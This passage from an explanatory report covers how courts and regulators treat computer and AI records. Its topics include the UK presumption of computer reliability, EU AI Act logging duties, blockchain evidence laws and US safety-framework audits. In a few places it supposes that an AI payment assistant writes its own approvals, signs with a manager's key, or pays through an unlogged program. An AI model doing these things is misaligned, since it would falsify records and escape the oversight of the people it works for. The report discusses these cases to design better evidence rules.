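Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March. By then the government preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. She expected prosecution guidance as well. Arbuthnot was willing to try this but complained that it left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place. The Bill became law on 29 April without the amendment, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026).

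Two days later, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, considered a draft. The minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), record its concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked. It approved the draft, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee signed in June, mostly came into force on 5 October, and their explanatory note lists nothing about computer evidence. No other rule on the subject appears to have taken effect since, so the presumption still applies.

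The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the draft as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admissibility, which the minutes identify as sections 117 and 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Section 117 deals with business documents. Section 129 applies when a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, and it requires proof that the information was accurate. If a clerk typed the 14,000 euros into the payment system, the prosecutors would have to prove that the clerk typed the right amount. If the AI assistant read the amount from an invoice, it's less clear that a person supplied it, so better compliance with section 129 might make little difference to records that AI agents create. Section 129 also expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set.

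Court rules probably can't abolish the presumption, because it comes from the common law. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) records the committee's agreement that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is also a question for the common law. Rules could still require prosecutors to identify the software they rely on, list its known faults and state who could alter its records. Those requirements would have helped sub-postmasters more than a restored section 69.

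### Which machines deserve a presumption

Breath tests are the best argument for keeping some presumption. The police may use only models the government has approved. The machine checks itself against a sample of known alcohol content before and after the driver blows, and it prints the results. Calling an engineer in every drink-driving case would cost a great deal and would rarely reveal anything that the printout didn't.

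Horizon had none of these features. It was far larger, its developers changed it constantly, and no independent body tested each version against known answers before the Post Office used its records in court. Its errors also depended on circumstances, such as a screen freezing at the wrong moment, so millions of correct transactions were weak evidence that a particular disputed one was correct.

The proof required could vary with the type of system. Probable Futures, a research project led from Northumbria University, proposed three tiers in its response to the consultation: complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated technologies, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules. It also proposed moving the burden of proof to the prosecution. Under such a scheme, Rule A's payment check would need relatively little scrutiny. Rule B's classifier would belong in the top tier, as would an AI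 system that reviewed a month of conversations and reported violations.

Complexity shouldn't be the only test, however. The payment check is simple, but the Norden entry proves nothing if the assistant could write its own approvals. The manager needs access to the records that could reveal this. Baroness Kidron asked the minister in March how someone accused because of a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system. A fair version of the presumption would therefore lapse if the company refused reasonable access or had failed to keep the records needed for a challenge.

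Prosecutors can reply that defendants would then demand source code in every case just to cause delay. A judge could limit that by requiring a specific reason, as the New Jersey court did in *State v. Pickett*. The manager might point out, for example, that the approval arrived while she was on a train with no signal. That would justify disclosing the approval system's sign-in records and access list, though not necessarily the code of every program on the server.

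### Laws for time-stamps, blockchains and hashes

The English presumption concerns whether a machine worked. Some newer laws attach presumptions or conditions to the cryptographic protection of a record, and the differences between them are easy to miss:

| Law | What the party needs | What the court presumes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, qualified time-stamp | A time-stamp from an approved provider | The date and time are accurate, and the data have not changed since | Whether the data were true or complete |
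| EU, qualified electronic ledger | A ledger run by one or more approved providers | The records are intact and in the right order in time | Whether the entries were true, and whether any are missing |
| Vermont, blockchain record | A valid use of blockchain technology | The record is authentic, and the stated person added it at the stated time | Whether its contents are true, valid or legally effective |
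| China, blockchain record | Data that match what the blockchain holds | The court may find that nobody altered the data after they went on the blockchain | Whether they were genuine before that |
| India, electronic record | A two-part certificate that includes a hash | Nothing, because the certificate is a condition for admission | Whether the record is accurate |

The European rules come from the eIDAS Regulation of 2014, which the EU amended in 2024 to cover ledgers. A provider is "qualified" if a national authority has approved it, and it must undergo an audit at least every two years. If a qualified provider causes damage by breaking the rules, the law presumes that it acted negligently or on purpose unless it proves otherwise. This gives the provider a reason to be careful, which an ordinary witness to a log may not have.

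If the company obtained a qualified time-stamp at 18:00 on 3 June, an opponent who claimed that someone had edited the log in July would have to rebut the presumption. The presumption wouldn't cover an edit made at noon on 3 June, before the time-stamp. Being hard to alter isn't enough to qualify a public blockchain such as Ethereum, because no approved provider manages it. The anchor that Bindschaedler and colleagues tested would get no presumption in an EU court. The court couldn't reject it merely for being electronic or unqualified, but the company would need an expert to prove its value as evidence.

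Besides creating the presumptions, Vermont's 2016 statute makes a blockchain record self-authenticating under the state's version of Rule 902 if a qualified person states under oath when the record entered the blockchain, when it was retrieved, and that keeping such records was regular practice. The opponent has to produce evidence against a presumed fact but doesn't bear the burden of proving that the record's contents are inaccurate.

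The presumption about identity is the risky one for AI agents. If the assistant can use the manager's signing key, an approval it records on the blockchain will carry the manager's name. The manager would then have to produce evidence that someone or something else had used the key. The company could avoid this by giving the assistant its own key, and a court should ask whether the company did so.

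In 2018, China's Supreme People's Court issued rules requiring the country's three specialised internet courts to accept electronic data if signatures, trusted time-stamps, hashes, blockchains or similar methods could prove it authentic, though using such a method did not guarantee that a record was genuine. The court's *Online Litigation Rules* of 2021 extended the use of blockchain evidence to courts generally. Under these rules, if an opponent gives reasons for doubting a record, the judge considers whether the storage platform meets official standards and whether the party offering the record has an interest in the platform or has interfered with it.

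The Chinese rules also cover data that were false before anyone stored them. When an opponent raises this with evidence or reasons, the judge looks at where the data came from, how a system generated them, and whether a notary, an independent witness or other records support them. The judge can ask the party offering the data to explain where the data came from. If the party can't, and nothing else corroborates the data, the court won't accept them as authentic. The bank's list is therefore more useful to the payment company than a second blockchain.

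India requires a certificate instead of creating a presumption. Its 2023 evidence act, the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, came into force in July 2024. Saxena (2026) argues in *How Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam Has Transformed Digital Evidence* that the act changed the law significantly, although many people dismiss the country's new criminal laws as colonial statutes under Indian names. The condition that the computer was operating properly predates the act. India had adopted it from an English statute on civil evidence, which England later repealed. The act added a second signature, from an expert, and a form for recording the record's hash and the method used to compute it.

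The form offers SHA-256, MD5 and SHA-1. SHA-256 remains secure, but researchers can construct two different files with the same MD5 or SHA-1 hash. Nobody can feasibly use this weakness to create a second file with the same hash as an existing log that somebody else wrote. However, a company that controlled its log from the start could in principle prepare two versions together, certify one and later produce the other. A court or opponent can prevent this by insisting on SHA-256.

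A more serious limitation is that the party offering the record certifies that its own computer was working properly, which is the same assurance Fujitsu gave about Horizon in its template. The expert's signature covers only the hash, which identifies the exact file.

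## What regulators require and accept as proof of compliance

Courts usually have to work with whatever records exist when a dispute begins, but regulators can require a company to keep records in advance, inspect them without a lawsuit, and fine the company if they are missing or false. Most of the rules cover which events to record and how long to keep the records, and few protect the records from tampering by the company itself.

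### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The European Union's AI Act requires logging only for "high-risk" systems. This category covers listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI safety components in regulated products such as lifts. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is its "provider" and the company that uses it is its "deployer", so a firm that builds an assistant for its own use is both.

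Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its life. The log must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, including the start and end of each use, the database searched, and the people who verified a match. For other systems, the provider must work out which events are relevant.

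A marked-up text of the amended Act from a law firm, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the duties to keep and hand over records:

| Article | Who must act | What they must do | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Provider | Keep the technical and quality-management documents | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months |
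| 21 | Provider | Give an authority access to those logs on a reasoned request | None stated |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months |

Neither these articles nor Article 12 mentions hashes, signatures, outside time-stamps or any other way of detecting later edits, so a text file that an administrator can rewrite could satisfy their wording. A regulator might argue that such a file doesn't provide the "level of traceability" that Article 12 requires, but a company could reply that legislators would have written in a requirement for tamper evidence if they had wanted one. Article 15, on cybersecurity, requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter how a system works. That might support protecting logs from intruders, but not from the company itself, which is not an unauthorised third party.

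The duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in the products covered by Annex I, they now apply from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. A private company could therefore sell a recruitment system in November 2027 and never come under the logging rules, as long as it did not significantly change the system's design.

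They probably wouldn't apply to the payment company's assistant either, because Annex III doesn't list paying suppliers or answering customers' general questions. If the company also used the assistant to rank job applicants, it would have to keep logs of that work, but it could still delete the payment log whenever its other legal duties allowed.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that a compliant log may not prove human oversight. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says an organisational chart doesn't prove it either.

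### Inspections and misleading answers

Regulation 2026/1744 also gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, new powers to supervise two kinds of AI system. The first is systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them, with exceptions for some uses such as law enforcement. The second is systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT is of the first kind because OpenAI develops both the model and the product. If the payment company builds its assistant on another firm's model, a national authority would normally supervise the assistant instead.

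For the systems it supervises, the Office can:

- order a company to give access to an AI system and explain it
- order it to retain all the data and documents needed to assess compliance
- enter its premises, copy its records and question its staff
- appoint independent experts and auditors to help

A company may ignore a simple request for information, but it can be fined for an incorrect or misleading reply. If the Office asks by formal decision, the company must answer and can also be fined for an incomplete answer. The maximum fine is 7.5 million euros or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies.

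These powers partly make up for the lack of cryptographic protection, because an inspector's copy of a log would expose later edits. But a retention order cannot recover entries the company has already deleted.

The effectiveness of guardrails already matters under one of the AI Act's bans. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A provider whose system wasn't built to produce such material can still break the ban if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate precautions. The regulation's introductory text lists classifiers and runtime guardrails among the possible precautions. Precautions count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood that the system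 will produce the material.

The ban depends on the broad reading, in the sense used for Rule B, so a log showing that the filter ran on every request would be weak evidence of compliance. A regulator could repeat the same prompts and see what the system produced.

### General-purpose models

Separate duties for companies that develop general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. These companies must keep documentation of training, testing and evaluation results for the AI Office. If a model's capabilities could create risks across the EU, the company must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

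Providers may rely on an approved code of practice to show that they comply. Those that don't follow one must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that following the code doesn't give a provider the legal presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. No such standard exists for general-purpose models, and by October the Commission hadn't asked for one.

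### Logging standards still in draft

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirement it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists record keeping through logging among the subjects on which the Commission requested standards.

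The European Parliament's briefing reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management, while the rest were still in development. The European logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May with a warning on its cover not to call it a European Standard yet. Its international counterpart, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026).

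Neither draft looks likely to make outside witnesses routine. The European draft has a clause on "log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy", but its table of contents puts that clause on the same page as several others, so it can hardly be detailed. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a clause-by-clause summary by a German engineering association, describes an earlier draft of the international standard. That draft covers when to log, which errors to record, secure backups and who may read, write or delete entries, but deliberately leaves the format open. Such access rules restrain employees and intruders, but the company that sets them can change them.

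In a dispute, the presumption of conformity would help the company show that its system could log the right kinds of event, but not that the entry for 3 June was true or that no payment was missing from the log.

Individuals have meanwhile proposed stricter log formats. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) describes one in a draft published through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed this one. The IETF's standard notice limits such drafts to six months and allows people to cite them only as "work in progress". A company that advertised its log as "IETF compliant" because it followed this draft would be misleading its customers.

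Sharif's format goes further than the AI Act. Every record must contain the hash of the previous one, as in the payment log's hash chain, and must state whether the action succeeded, failed or was denied. But it has several weaknesses as evidence:

- Signatures are optional, and the agent signs with its own key. The payment assistant would be vouching for its own account of what it did.
- A record of a tool call must include a hash of the parameters, not the parameters themselves. The entry for Norden Supplies wouldn't show 14,000 euros unless someone had also kept the payment order.
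- Each session starts a new chain. Deleting a whole session therefore breaks no hash.
- The format forbids backdated times, but someone checking the chain can only confirm that the times never run backwards.

The draft also wrongly describes Article 12(2) as requiring logs to conform to recognised standards or common specifications.

### Product liability and withheld evidence

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives companies a stronger reason to produce their records. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

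Imagine that the company launches a new version of its assistant in January 2027, and in June that version gives a customer the dangerous advice about cleaning products. The procedure would be roughly this:

1. The customer presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a saved copy of the answer and medical records.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. It must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.
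3. If the company doesn't disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective.
4. The company can try to rebut that presumption.

The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The directive's introductory text gives the example of a product that cannot log its operation as the law requires. A provider whose high-risk system lacks the logs required by Article 12 could therefore face a disadvantage in a lawsuit as well as a fine.

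The duty to disclose covers evidence at a company's disposal, so a company that never logged the conversation is in a different position from one that hides the log. Even without a log, the court must presume a defect or its role in the injury if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the customer shows that it is likely. It is unknown how willing national courts will be to call an AI system excessively complex.

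The six-month minimum for keeping logs is much shorter than the time limit for these claims. An injured person normally has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. If a company deletes its logs after six months, they could be gone two and a half years before the deadline. That would often hurt the customer, but it could also deprive the company of its best defence, for instance if the customer had altered the screenshot.

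The company has two stronger objections. The directive covers injury and damage to private property but not ordinary financial losses, so it wouldn't cover the 14,000 euros. The company could also argue that the dangerous answer was information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, a newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the error didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

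A chatbot is easier to describe as defective than a newspaper, because its software generates the advice and its filter failed to block it. But the directive doesn't settle whether that difference matters, and a court that accepted the comparison with *Krone* might never examine the company's logs.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states regulate the companies that train the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. The payment company is far too small to be covered, but its model supplier might be.

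These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

The law also makes it illegal to publish a materially false or misleading statement about compliance with the framework. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who never checked whether a promised filter was switched on might be sincere, but would have trouble showing that the claim was reasonable. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

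New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is broadly similar to California's law, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature first passed, in June 2025, had a much better provision on evidence. Developers would have had to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them, and keep those records for five years after retiring the model. The final law, which was revised to be closer to California's, doesn't appear to include that provision.

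Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, although the audits don't begin until 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In California and New York, officials will mostly depend on what developers publish, what employees report and what investigations uncover.

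### Auditing a published safety framework

A framework usually commits the developer to procedures as well as technical safeguards. An auditor would first establish which version was in force on the day in question, because a developer could loosen the framework shortly before a release. California requires large developers to publish and justify material changes within 30 days, so the published versions should show such a change. A timestamp from an outside party on each version would make their order hard to dispute.

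The auditor then needs evidence for each promise, preferably including some that the developer didn't write:

| Promise in the framework | Developer's records to inspect | Outside or independent check |
|---|---|---|
| "We test every new model before release" | A list of models, and evaluation records dated before each release | Cloud bills and customers' version names, to find models missing from the list |
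| "A high score triggers extra safeguards" | The threshold set beforehand, the raw answers and any repeat tests | The auditor regrades a sample of answers |
| "A filter screens every request" | Server settings, installation records and attestations | The auditor sends test requests from ordinary customer accounts |
| "A safety committee can stop a release" | Minutes, the evidence members saw, and when they saw it | Private interviews with members and with staff who objected |
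| "We report serious incidents on time" | Internal messages showing when staff first knew | Complaints from users and outside researchers |

The first row is the most important, because no later check would cover a missing model. A developer may release only a dozen models a year, so the auditor can examine all of them. Those models receive far too many requests to examine each one, so the auditor has to sample them.

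Financial auditors distinguish between a control's design and its operation over a period. For an AI safety filter, an auditor would test the design by reading the code and the operation by checking what the filter did on many different days. Auditors often examine 25 to 60 cases of a control that runs many times a day. If none of 60 randomly chosen cases shows a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 5%. That may be good enough for expense claims, but a filter meant to prevent help with biological weapons needs a much larger sample and deliberate attempts to defeat it.

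A favourable audit could still leave the public poorly protected. If a developer's framework commits it only to "consider" extra safeguards above a threshold, the record of a ten-minute discussion would prove compliance. A developer that chooses and pays its auditor may also prefer a lenient one. Auditors should therefore publish the evidence they relied on and state what they couldn't examine. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms, and auditors who can't examine something or reach an opinion must explain why in their report.

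### Claims that need evidence before publication

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can use its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices to challenge a false claim about safety, even without a law on AI. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

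These demands show that, besides the published policy, an investigator wants to know which incidents tested it and who knew about them. A company that could offer only its system cards and blog posts would answer such a demand poorly. The demands don't mean that either company broke the law.

The FTC has completed a case about an AI classifier. Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the developers had trained it only on academic writing, and that independent tests on general text found an accuracy of 53%, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

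Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC made its order final in August 2025. Under the order, the company may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must keep that evidence and submit compliance reports.

The timing requirement reflects a long-standing FTC principle that an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If the payment company advertised in April that its assistant "never gives dangerous advice", the 3,000 clean answers from May would come too late to justify the advertisement, and they also wouldn't support the word "never". The company could more safely publish the number of tests, the kinds of question and the upper bound on the failure rate.

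A regulator checking whether an accuracy figure was misleading would first compare the test material with the advertised use. That comparison could also count against the May test.

### Brokers' audit trails

American stockbrokers have had to meet strict rules on electronic records since 1997. Under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a broker that kept its records electronically had to use storage that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many"). In 2022 the SEC added an alternative. A broker may now use ordinary storage if it keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail that records:

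- every change to a record and every deletion
- when each of these happened
- who did it, where applicable
- whatever else is needed to show that the record is authentic and to recreate the original

If an administrator changed 14,000 euros to 9,400 in the working file, the audit trail would keep the old figure, the administrator's name and the time of the change. WORM storage would prevent the administrator from overwriting the original.

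The SEC made the change because many firms did their daily work in one system and copied records to a separate WORM archive that existed only to satisfy the rule. Under the new option, regulators can examine the system employees use. That may produce better evidence, because staff are more likely to notice a wrong figure in a system they rely on than in an archive they don't use.

The alternative is weaker against a dishonest firm because the firm controls both the records and the audit trail, and the rule requires no outside witness or published hash. The SEC's amendment also relaxed an older safeguard, which required each firm with electronic records to have an outside party that could retrieve them and had promised to give them to regulators. A senior executive of the firm may now fill that role instead.

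AI agents fit awkwardly into this scheme because the rule requires the identity of the "individual" who changed a record, where applicable, and an agent isn't an individual. As with signing keys, a broker should therefore give each agent its own account and record who authorised it.

### When existing records were not good enough

In December 2016 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers, fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for failing to keep electronic records in the required "write once, read many" (WORM) format, which prevents alteration. The failures affected millions of records, and at some firms hundreds of millions. FINRA didn't have to prove that anyone had altered a record, because storing records in a format that allowed alteration was itself the breach.

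Under a rule like that, the payment company would be liable for keeping its log in an editable file, whether or not anyone had edited the Norden entry. The AI Act has no equivalent, so a regulator who suspected an edit would have to find evidence of it.

Secure storage preserves only the messages that reach it. In December 2021 the SEC fined J.P. Morgan Securities $125 million because employees, including supervisors, had discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email. The firm had an archive but admitted that it hadn't kept these messages. An AI agent that can pay suppliers through a second, unlogged program creates the same problem.

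### Drug makers' electronic records

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has an older model that covers more of the process. Its regulation 21 CFR Part 11, also from 1997, applies to electronic records that drug makers and other regulated companies must keep. Companies must validate that their systems are accurate, reliable and able to detect altered records. They must also keep secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails, and changes to a record may not obscure the earlier information.

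Part 11 is more precise than Rule A about approvals. It requires an electronic signature to show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. The company must also link the signature to its record so that nobody can move it to another record. If Rule A had required the same, the word "approved" alone in the Norden entry would have been inadequate, because the entry would also have had to identify the manager and tie the approval to the 14,000-euro payment.

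Part 11 doesn't require hash chains or outside witnesses. For systems where the company doesn't control access, it mentions encryption and digital signatures as additional measures to use where necessary. In 2003, the FDA announced that it would generally not enforce Part 11's specific requirements on validation and audit trails, though companies still had to meet the record-keeping duties in other drug regulations. Strict rules had proved costly, and the agency worried that they were discouraging useful technology. Similar rules for AI logs would probably draw the same complaint.

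Part 11 depends heavily on inspectors who check the data behind the final report. In 2005 the FDA investigated Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, and found that its printed test results, which had been available to earlier inspectors, didn't match the raw data in its laboratory computers. Staff had replaced failing results with passing ones. Able recalled all its products and filed for bankruptcy that year, and four former employees later pleaded guilty to criminal charges.
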